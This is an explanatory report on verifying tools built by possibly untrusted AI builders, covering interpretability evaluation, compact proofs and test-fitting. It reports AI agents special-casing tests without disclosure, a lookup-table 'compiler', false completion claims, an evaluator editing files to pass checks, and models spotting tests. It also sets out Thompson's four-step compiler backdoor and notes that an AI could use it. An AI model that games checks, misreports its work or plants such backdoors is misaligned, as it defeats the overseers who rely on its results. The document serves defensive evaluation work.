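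*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports how much such choices affect the IOI circuit's faithfulness score. The score changed when the researchers cut connections instead of removing whole components. It tended to be lower when they used outputs from random sentences instead of averages. When they used averages, the score rose as they averaged over more sentences. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

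Averaging can hide such differences. Suppose the full model scores 5 on each of two sentences, and the circuit scores 8 on one and 2 on the other. Both have an average score of 5, so a faithfulness score based on averages is 100%, although the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. Averaging the absolute gap on each sentence instead gives 3, which shows the mismatch.

Measuring only the damage from removing a circuit can mislead too. Shi and colleagues replaced the removed values with values from a similar sentence with different key words. For the IOI and greater-than tasks, replacing everything in the network did less damage than replacing the circuit alone. This didn't happen when they replaced the values with zeros, so they concluded that measuring this damage isn't enough to judge a circuit.

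A builder who can choose between two ways of dividing the network, three kinds of replacement value and three metrics has 18 versions of a test, and can report whichever gives the most favorable result. The examiner should choose one version before seeing any results, then run several others to check whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

### Checking an AI's research with another AI

A builder may deliver a whole research project instead of a single claim. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that examines such projects by running their code. It expects a plan, the code, a guide to the code and a report, and it goes through a checklist in three areas:

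- Coherence: do the conclusions match the results, and does the code do what the plan describes?
- Reproducibility: does the code run, and can a fresh session that hasn't seen the report get the same results to within 5%?
- Generalisability: does the finding hold for at least one new input and one other model?

The researchers tried the checklist on 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, half by repeating known studies and half by investigating open questions, and people produced the other ten. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Projects could also fail a check for duplicated code or for steps that crashed, even though the AI often fixed the crashes straight afterwards, so these figures don't mean that most of the findings were false. None of the 20 AI projects gave proper measures of uncertainty for their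 main results.

Some of the failures were serious. In a repeat of the IOI study, the AI's circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong one. The AI nevertheless concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. In another project, removing the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. In a third, the AI reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full data was 0.72, so the omission did not make the result look stronger.

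In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about an earlier version of the system, Tan describes an AI whose "validation" only checked whether a component was in a list and never ran the model. Bai, Holtzman and Tan's blog post *MechEvalAgent* (2025) mentions reports that described ablation studies missing from the code. An examiner who read only the reports would have missed both problems.

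Human reviewers used the same checklist and found 87 problems in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. If all of these problems are real, Mills's formula gives an estimated total of 87 × 118/67, or about 153, including about 15 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, since people and AI systems are likely to overlook some of the same subtle mistakes. The comparison is limited because only one person reviewed each project and the reviewers had all helped write the study.

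MechEvalAgent, which could run the projects' code, agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of checklist items, compared with about 45% for versions that could only read the projects. The generalisability check is much weaker, because the system may try up to three alternative models or data sets and needs only one success. A finding that held for only a third of models would pass about 70% of the time if the system tried three at random.

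The evaluator also needs checking. In early runs, it sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions, so the researchers restricted its access to the files and tracked changes. Bai and colleagues also found that it tended to avoid negative verdicts. It uses the same model to repeat the work, so a shared misconception or a memory of the published study could survive the check. Tan concedes that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator. A partial answer is to plant faults in sound projects, such as a missing ablation or a changed sign, and count how many the evaluator reports.

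### Explanations that predict behaviour

We can also judge an explanation by testing whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) built a system called CHIVE to run such tests on a large scale. It looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's ordinary responses, then edits the prompt to find the cause.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the inputs to "a" and "b" and left the rest of the program alone, Gemma made this mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the misleading names were apparently the cause.

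The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims with a fixed form. Each claim includes a behaviour, how often it occurs, one edit, and a prediction that the edit will change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded the rest. The correct answers therefore come from running the model rather than from an AI's opinion about the cause.

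They then asked AI agents to estimate the probability that each claim was true. Some agents saw only the transcript (the prompt and the response). Others could also use one of three tools up to five times per claim: an activation oracle, an SAE with labelled latents, or a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma; guessing would score 0.5.

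| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two tools made Gemini much worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the model under study. Changing the number of tool calls didn't help, and neither did having another AI improve the instructions overnight.

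The agents did use the tools' output. With the NLA, Opus predicted more often that an edit wouldn't matter, so its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits with no effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Most of their other content was already visible in the transcript.

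Similar tools had helped in some earlier tests with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the traces that narrow training leaves in the activations. But the cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary phrase that anyone can read, and it is hard to tell which phrase mattered.

### Useful tools and correct tools

The CHIVE result is good evidence that these tools add little when an agent can read the transcript and has to predict the effect of an edit. It doesn't show that their output is wrong. For example, the feature lister may output "legal language" for a rental contract, which is correct but already obvious to anyone who has read the contract.

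A correct description can even make predictions worse. In one test, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma chose "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA described Gemma as listing famous streamers, so the agent concluded that the default didn't matter. When the researchers changed the default, the behaviour disappeared. The NLA may have correctly described what Gemma represented at that point, and the agent may have drawn the wrong conclusion about the cause.

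A tool could also be useful without being correct. A program that ignored the activations and wrote a clever analysis of the transcript might help a weak predictor. To check whether a tool describes the network's internals correctly, an examiner has to intervene on those internals or use networks with known contents. The CHIVE test excluded interventions because they would come close to running the experiment that the agents had to predict.

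The results may be poor because the activations don't contain enough information about causes, because the tools fail to extract it, or because the agents can't use it. Some of the edits may also have effects that nobody could predict without trying them, so the best achievable score is unknown.

Most of the behaviours in the test were simple, such as coding mistakes. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic uses these tools on more complicated questions, such as whether a model knew it was hiding misbehaviour. In such cases, the internal representations might be clearer, and reading the transcript may not be enough. But the answers are hard to check, so the researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence".

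Karvonen and colleagues also recommend separating what a tool reveals from what the transcript already shows. They took four published cases in which researchers had used an NLA to find the cause of a strange behaviour, and described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models that had no access to the NLA. In every case, both models named the published cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. An examiner should therefore ask a capable model for its best guesses before running the builder's tool, and credit the tool only for what it adds to those guesses.

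## Interpretability claims as proofs

The tests in the previous section use sampled inputs, so a claim can pass them and still fail on an input nobody tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. The examiner doesn't have to trust the author of the explanation, because a bad explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

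### How the verifier uses an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, write the verifier as V(θ, E), a program that takes a network's weights θ and an explanation E and returns a number. Someone has to prove once that, for all weights and all explanations,

V(θ, E) ≤ the accuracy of the network with weights θ

After that, running V on a particular network gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

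Suppose a network adds the outputs of two parts, A and B. A always gives the right answer a lead of at least 5 over the others and, according to the explanation, B makes no difference. The verifier uses the weights to calculate the most that B could ever take off the lead, so its guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong. If the most B could take off is 2, the lead is always at least 3 and every answer is right. If the explanation is wrong and B could take off 8, the verifier can't rule out a lead of −3, so it counts the answers as wrong, and the guarantee is true but useless.

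Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation", because it gives the unexplained parts of the network the values that would do the most damage.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes 102 versions of a verifier with the explanation built in. Each version combines a calculation on the model's weights with a mathematical argument that the calculation never overestimates the model's accuracy. An examiner can accept an explanation from an untrusted builder, but has to check that argument or have a proof kernel check it.

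### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and each transformer saw less than 2.5% of them in training. On average, the transformers answer 99.92% of all inputs correctly.

The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so for the input 10, 50, 20, 30, the 50 gets nearly all the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

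The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. A shorter proof replaces each input with simpler ones. For the input 10, 50, 20, 30, the verifier keeps the largest number, 50, and the last number, 30, because the network gives its answer at the last position. It fills the other places with copies of a single number from the input, such as 10 or 20. If the network is right on all these simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original. Roughly, this is because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 10s and 20s can't do more harm than copies of whichever number is worse.

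The largest number, the last number and one smaller number form only about 87,000 combinations. For each combination, the verifier considers how many copies there could be and assumes the worst order. It also calculates the main matrices once and reuses them. The table gives the average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
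| Use the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Consider numbers only in pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Numbers in pairs, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Numbers in pairs, with the cheapest approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

Even 28.3% is well above the roughly 6% that a program would score by always answering 63. But the shorter proofs establish much less accuracy than the networks actually have.

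The "mean+diff" trick doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation. Suppose two parts, A and B, both depend on the last number. When it is small, A adds 10 to the lead and B subtracts 8. When it is large, A adds nothing and B adds 8, so the lead is never below 2. A verifier that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 − 8 = −8, which would require the last number to be both large and small. The trick moves the part of B that depends on the last number into the calculation for A, which gives the correct minimum of 2.

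An explanation that yields only a weak guarantee may still be right, because a cleverer verifier might get more out of it. Brute force gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so the examiner has to consider the length of the proof as well as the strength of the guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of one kind, networks that fitted the explanation more closely tended to get stronger guarantees.

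The advantage over brute force grows quickly as inputs get longer. For 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The proof with simpler inputs took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4% on average.

### Structureless error

Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle is what they call structureless error. An explanation of a network is never exact, and each approximation leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. When nobody knows how these remainders combine, the verifier has to assume they combine in the worst possible way.

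If 100 errors of 0.01 each have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 1. If a network's right answers lead by 0.5, the errors probably won't change them, but a verifier that has to allow for the worst case can't guarantee any of those answers. The gap between the worst case and the real error can also grow from layer to layer. If the worst case grew tenfold in each layer, an error bound of 0.001 would become 100 after five layers, even if the real error stayed tiny.

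The researchers studied a network with only one layer. Its attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a single simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the product. Approximating the product by this pattern works well. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately to save work, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

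Multiplying the matrices out would show how much the errors cancel, but the short proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in a neural network. If so, better interpretability research wouldn't remove the problem.

### Choosing between rival explanations

Compact proofs can help when two explanations conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two research teams studied networks trained on the same task and reached contradictory explanations that both seemed valid. The task was to combine two operations from a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering five objects.

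*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tests one of the published explanations, which uses subsets of the group called cosets, against a new one. The researchers trained 100 networks with one hidden layer and wrote a verifier for each explanation. The verifier for cosets gave no useful guarantee for any network. The verifier for the new explanation ran faster than brute force and gave good guarantees for some networks but not others. For many of the networks without good guarantees, the researchers found a specific way the network differed from their explanation.

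The coset explanation may still be partly right. Its verifier could guarantee something about an idealised version of each network, but the real network differed too much from the ideal for the guarantee to apply.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply proofs to circuits in image networks. Their search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. A removal stands only if a neural-network verifier proves that, for every image z within a small distance ε of a test image,

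|f_G(z) − f_C(z)| ≤ δ

Here f_G is the full network's score for the right answer, f_C is the circuit's score, and δ is the permitted difference. The researchers join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, so an existing verifier can compare them.

They compared these circuits with ordinary ones, which the same search found using only the test images. Each circuit had to work for three images. The table gives average sizes and times, and the fourth column gives the share of ordinary circuits that also stayed within δ for all the nearby images.

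| Images | Components in the network | Circuit size, ordinary and proved | Ordinary circuits that held nearby | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 and 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 and 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 and 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Runways | 8 filters | 5.8 and 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

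All the proved circuits held, as they must by design, and were only slightly larger. The ordinary search took less than a second, so the guarantee adds a lot of computing time even for networks this small.

The proof is also narrow. For the digits, it covers three images and changes of at most 0.01 to each pixel. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05, the circuits needed an average of 28.75 of the 31 neurons, which is nearly the whole network, so they explained very little. The condition covers only the score of the right answer, so the circuit could still score a different answer higher. The researchers also tried a stricter version that compares the right answer with its closest rival.

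Another of their guarantees prevents a builder from exploiting the choice of replacement values for removed components. The verifier proves that the circuit works with any replacement values that some input in a chosen region would produce. Only 33% to 63% of circuits found by replacing values with zeros or averages met this standard, while all the proved circuits, which were about the same size, met it.

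Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". Suppose three components compute y, x and x, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x cancel, so the output is y. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, but removing both doesn't. A tool that tests components one at a time would report that all three are necessary. The researchers prove that this can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, and give conditions under which that is true.

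The network for digits has 10,479 parameters. Judging by their layers, the other three have between about 100,000 and 300,000.

### Axioms for a valid description

A circuit can match a network's answers even when its description gets the intermediate steps wrong. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal et al., 2024) sets out conditions that a step-by-step description should meet. It adapts abstract interpretation, a method of analysing programs with simplified values. For example, the signs of −3, 7 and −2 are enough to work out that their product is positive.

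Their definition uses two translations. Abstraction turns a network's activations into the symbols that the description uses, and concretisation turns symbols back into activations. Four axioms must each hold on a random input with probability at least 1 − ε:

- Prefix equivalence: after running both from the start to any given step, the network's translated activations match the description's symbols.
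- Component equivalence: each step of the description gives the right symbols when it starts from the network's own translated activations.
- Prefix replaceability: replacing all the network's steps up to a given point with the description's leaves the final answer unchanged.
- Component replaceability: replacing any single step leaves the final answer unchanged.

The axioms about prefixes matter because errors can add up across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole description could be wrong on up to half of all inputs.

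Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and five variables has a solution. They say the first layer reads the clauses and 34 neurons in the second layer test different true-or-false assignments. They compared two accounts of what these neurons do, one simple and one more complicated. The simple account was wrong about the neurons on about 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the complicated one. But replacing the network's own steps with the simple account changed only 0.3% of the final answers, while replacing them with the complicated one changed 1.3%. An examiner who looked only at the final answers would therefore have preferred the account that describes the neurons less accurately.

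All these error rates come from samples. For instance, the description of the first layer made no mistakes on the test formulas, which gives an upper bound on ε of about 0.00004 with 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for a tool that finds every planted fault. The researchers also used the solver Z3 to check whether their description of the neurons could handle every formula. This tests only the description and can't show that the network follows it.

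A builder can also improve the result by adjusting the translations. In the formula network, the researchers had to make the translated activations stronger than the cut-off they used for reading them. Without this, the share of changed answers rose to 13.5% for the simple account and 24.9% for the complicated one. They also tested a published description of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The match was perfect when they counted internal values as equal if they had the same effect on the output, but one step failed the equivalence axioms completely when they rounded the values to one decimal place instead. The examiner should therefore set the translations and the meaning of "equal" before seeing the results.

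### Whether proofs can work for larger models

The networks in these proofs are all far smaller than language models. Even the smallest Pythia model that Heap and colleagues studied has 70 million parameters, thousands of times as many as the networks that find the largest number. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their method can scale, and argue that the answer depends largely on whether interpretability can scale. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

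Faster verifiers wouldn't solve the problem of structureless error, though. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with "heuristic guarantees" about typical cases, and cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. This approach treats quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For the 100 errors of 0.01, it gives a typical total of 0.1 instead of the worst case of 1. If someone then shows that 50 of the errors always have the same sign, the estimate rises to about 0.5.

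Heuristic guarantees might scale much better than worst-case proofs, but a dishonest builder could exploit them by leaving out information. A builder who knew that the 50 errors were related could omit this, and the estimate would be too favourable. Leaving information out of a worst-case proof can only weaken the bound, which is why compact proofs are useful with an untrusted builder. Heuristic guarantees therefore seem better suited to honest mistakes than to deception. Gross and colleagues mention them only as a direction for future work, so their paper offers no evidence that heuristic guarantees would succeed where worst-case proofs fail.

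### What the examiner still has to trust

The examiner has to trust both the verifier's code and the argument behind it. One wrong sign could turn a minimum into a maximum. The guaranteed accuracy should never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights or the explanation, so the examiner can test the code on tiny networks with random weights and nonsense explanations, computing the true accuracy by brute force. If the guaranteed accuracy is ever higher, the verifier is wrong.

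Rounding is another gap, as it is for other neural-network verifiers. Gross and colleagues explain how to allow for it, both in the network and in the calculation of the bound, and expect existing methods to be good enough. But they leave this to future work, so strictly speaking their guarantees apply to idealised networks without rounding error.

The proved property may also be the wrong one. Accuracy is an average, and a guarantee of 95.3% allows mistakes on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. A model with a backdoor that works on a single secret input could still meet that guarantee. An examiner worried about backdoors needs a guarantee for every input that matters, and must be able to state exactly what the right output is. The right output is easy to state when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of "legal language" that would let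 a verifier prove the feature lister right.

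## Builders that fit the tests or work against them

A tool's pass rate indicates how it will do in real use only if it works the same way there as it does on the tests. This stops being true if the builder can see the tests, guess what they will look like, or influence how the examiner chooses or scores them.

Suppose a bug finder guesses whether each program is a test and reports faults only if it guesses yes. The examiner plants 100 faults and the tool finds them all, which would normally put the upper bound on its miss rate at about 3%. In real use, the tool guesses no and misses every fault. The 3% bound applies only to faults in programs the tool takes for tests.

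The chance of catching the tool depends on how many test cases it fails to recognise as tests, so planting more faults of the same kind won't help. If the tool has a 99% chance of recognising each test case, it finds all of 100 planted faults 37% of the time. If the chance is 95%, it does so less than 1% of the time, so a few realistic cases would probably expose it. A tool that fails on only one real program in a hundred is much harder to catch, because the examiner would need about 300 realistic cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

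Without meaning to deceive anyone, a builder can produce a tool that works only on the visible tests. One example is a program that stores the answers to those tests.

### How often coding agents fit the tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing coding problems to contradict the problems' written descriptions. They told the agents to follow the descriptions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. With one expected value changed in each problem, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks that involved repairing large software projects, but 2.9% of the short algorithm problems. On one set of problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

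In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the algorithm problems to newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Every cheat was a special case written to satisfy the failing test, and in 16 of 55 cheats the agent wrote the special case before running any tests. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents admitted the special case all 55 times. In 52 cheats by Sonnet and Opus, the agent never mentioned the special case without being asked.

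These rates don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, because an agent with an impossible task can only cheat or fail. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks that agents could solve honestly, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined them. One agent wrote a "compiler" that looked up stored answers in a 2,900-line table and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler, but it passed only 53% of the visible tests, so the automatic search chose the table.

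Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, features worked on their own but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

A gap between the two scores can also come from what the tests leave out. Claude's C Compiler, which Claude wrote under human supervision, passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. The difference arose mainly because the compiler accepted invalid programs, and the test suite used during its development contained only valid ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but it looks more like an honest mistake that those tests couldn't reveal.

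*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build other AI agents from a written requirement. Of the 50 agents built from scratch, 11 scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible test cases, but those 11 averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. Unfinished work could explain much of this gap, because each task had only two visible cases and the held-out cases also covered parts of the requirement that those two left out. But the paper also found that builders had fitted their work to the visible cases in 14 of 25 attempts to improve an existing agent's score. Nine of 61 final reports claimed work was complete when the builder's own records contradicted this, so examiners can't rely on asking the builder.

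*OWE-Bench* (2026) notes that a raw gap is not evidence of overfitting, because the hidden cases may be harder. It therefore compares the agents' gap with that of a reference design on the same cases. An examiner can make the same comparison using a trusted tool. If the trusted tool drops from 95% to 85% on the hidden cases and the builder's tool drops from 95% to 60%, harder cases probably explain about ten points of the builder's 35-point drop.

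Hidden tests can also check requirements that the visible ones don't cover. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), 644 software repairs passed the functional tests, but 34.3% of them failed a second set of tests for other constraints on the repair.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Cheating can make a test result almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

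METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. With its standard set-up, it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
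| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for checking whether a tool does its job, but it can underestimate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. An examiner should choose the scoring rule before running the tests and report the result under the other rules too.

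### Countermeasures and their costs

The simplest countermeasure is to hide the tests. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored ordinary performance, but it didn't stop them from special-casing the tests. When agents could stop and report a faulty task, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% on one set of tasks, but this option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

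The examiner can also write new tests after the builder delivers the tool, so that the tool can't contain stored answers to them. Each test is new only until the builder learns the result. In the production mode of *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), hidden tests that the agent fails become visible so that the builder can fix the problem, and the examiner then needs new ones. Even a result of only "pass" or "fail" gives the builder some information. If a bad tool has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the builder submits 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

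Fresh tests may still look like tests, so some should come from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated coding sessions based on tasks that their own staff had given Claude. Models could hardly tell these from the real sessions, but they were better at telling invented sabotage scenarios apart from them. With real cases, nobody knows the right answers in advance. An examiner testing a bug finder can wait for users to find faults and then check whether the tool had reported them, but waiting won't reveal the right answer for the feature lister.

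Metamorphic relations avoid this problem because they work on real inputs whose correct answers are unknown. The examiner should choose them after delivery so that the builder can't fit the tool to them. The drawback is the work of proving that each relation holds.

Without network access, a tool can't look up answers or receive a signal that a test is under way. Ghosh ran each agent in a container without a network and kept the test records where the agent couldn't edit them. But some tools need an online language model and can't run this way. If a tool has a network connection in real use but not during tests, it can use the difference to detect that it is being tested, so the examiner should isolate it in both settings.

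A warning is easy to add and can reduce cheating. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks without one, on eight when Ghosh told it that an AI would review the session, and on one when he told it not to special-case tests. It passed about as many ordinary tasks with the warnings as without them. Warnings are useful against test-fitting, but a deceptive builder might only become more careful. The same is true of *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which plants opportunities to cheat and automatically detects when an agent takes one.

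Finally, the examiner needs to know that the program they run comes from the source code they read. In a deterministic rebuild, the examiner compiles the source and checks that the result matches the delivered file byte for byte. This requires removing anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps. Rebuilding an SAE means repeating the training with the same data and random seed, which takes as much compute as the original training and may still give slightly different numbers because of rounding.

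### Thompson's compiler

A rebuild can also mislead if the compiler has been tampered with. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to hide a backdoor in a compiler whose source code looks clean. The compiler is written in the language it compiles, so each version compiles the next. The attack has four steps:

1. Change the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
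2. Add a second change, so that when the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. Compile this source and install the resulting compiler.
4. Delete both changes from the source.

Anyone who reads the source now finds nothing wrong, but when they compile it, the installed compiler puts both changes back. Thompson concluded that reading source code, however carefully, can't make an untrusted program safe to use.

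An AI that wrote a compiler as well as the tools people compile with it could use the same trick.

### Diverse double-compiling

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) shows how a second compiler can be used to detect this attack. Wheeler credits the idea to Henry Spencer, who posted it in 1998, and discusses it at greater length in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

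Call the suspect compiler A, its supposed source code S and the second compiler T. The examiner then takes four steps:

1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. A tampered compiler can pass this step, but a failure means that the later comparison won't work.
2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, X. It contains different machine code from A, because T translates differently, but it should behave as S describes.
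3. Compile S with X to get Y.
4. Compare Y with A, byte for byte.

If A really comes from S, then A and X are two versions of the same program and must produce the same output from the same input. A turns S into A, so X must also turn S into A, which makes Y identical to A. A played no part in making X, so if A contains a hidden backdoor, X doesn't have it. Y is then clean as well and differs from A.

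This assumes that T doesn't share the tampering. T can have bugs or even other backdoors, as long as they don't affect this compilation in the same way. Wheeler recommends a T that is unrelated to A, and preferably older, so using two compilers written by the same AI would be a poor choice. An older T seems especially useful when the builder is an AI, because a compiler from before the builder existed is unlikely to contain a backdoor designed for it. The examiner still needs an authentic old copy, since someone could have altered the one online.

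The method also needs a deterministic compiler, a T that can compile S, and computers isolated from outside networks. Wheeler suggests that a few trusted organisations do the work and publish fingerprints of the compilers they have checked. He demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler, using gcc as T. A match shows only that A corresponds to S, so any backdoor or mistake in S will also be in A.

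Wheeler writes that nobody detected the tampered compiler when Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, reports instead that someone noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. If so, the compiler would have failed step 1.

### Which checks work against which builders

The table gives rough judgements, not measurements, of how each check holds up when the examiner runs it without the builder's help.

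| Check | Honest error | Test-fitting | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Good for similar faults | Good only if the faults are new | Weak unless they look natural |
| Synthetic data and known networks | Good | Weak if public, better if hidden | Weak, because they are easy to recognise |
| Null tests | Good for one kind of error | Fair | Weak |
| Metamorphic relations | Good, except for consistent errors | Good if chosen after delivery | Fair on real inputs |
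| Independent reimplementation | Good, except for common mistakes | Good on fresh inputs | Good on real inputs if the second author is independent |
| Interventions on a network | Good with enough data | Weak if the builder chooses the test | Fair if the examiner chooses the test |
| Certificates and compact proofs | Strong for the stated claim | Strong for the stated claim | Strong unless the checker has a bug |
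| Diverse double-compiling | Finds some compiler bugs | Little use | Strong against hidden changes to a compiler |

When a tool's results come with certificates, its builder gains nothing by recognising a test. But a deceptive builder can look for bugs in the checker, and false proofs have already passed two Lean kernels.

Where no certificate exists, the best check against deception is probably to reimplement the tool independently and compare the two versions' outputs on real inputs. For example, if a tool passes every metamorphic test but always leaves out one particular neuron, an independent implementation of the same method would list that neuron.

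### Whether builders sabotage tools on purpose

There is no evidence that today's models sabotage tools on purpose, so preparing for deception may seem premature. Souly and colleagues gave four models opportunities to sabotage simulated safety research and found no confirmed case. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) also reports that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, although some have shown signs of covertly underperforming.

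This evidence is reassuring but limited. Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5 and three Claude models, and newer models have since replaced all four. They concede that they could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught. When it could reason before answering, one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test.

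Test-fitting is common enough to weaken several checks, even if no model ever sabotages a tool. Once a builder has fitted a tool to planted faults or public benchmarks, examiners can learn little from its results on them. Every examiner should therefore use new tests and keep them hidden from the builder. Diverse double-compiling takes more work, so it may be worth reserving for tools where a hidden backdoor would do serious harm.

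Examiners may still need to be careful if future models visibly cheat less. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models show much less misbehaviour, METR may become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection.
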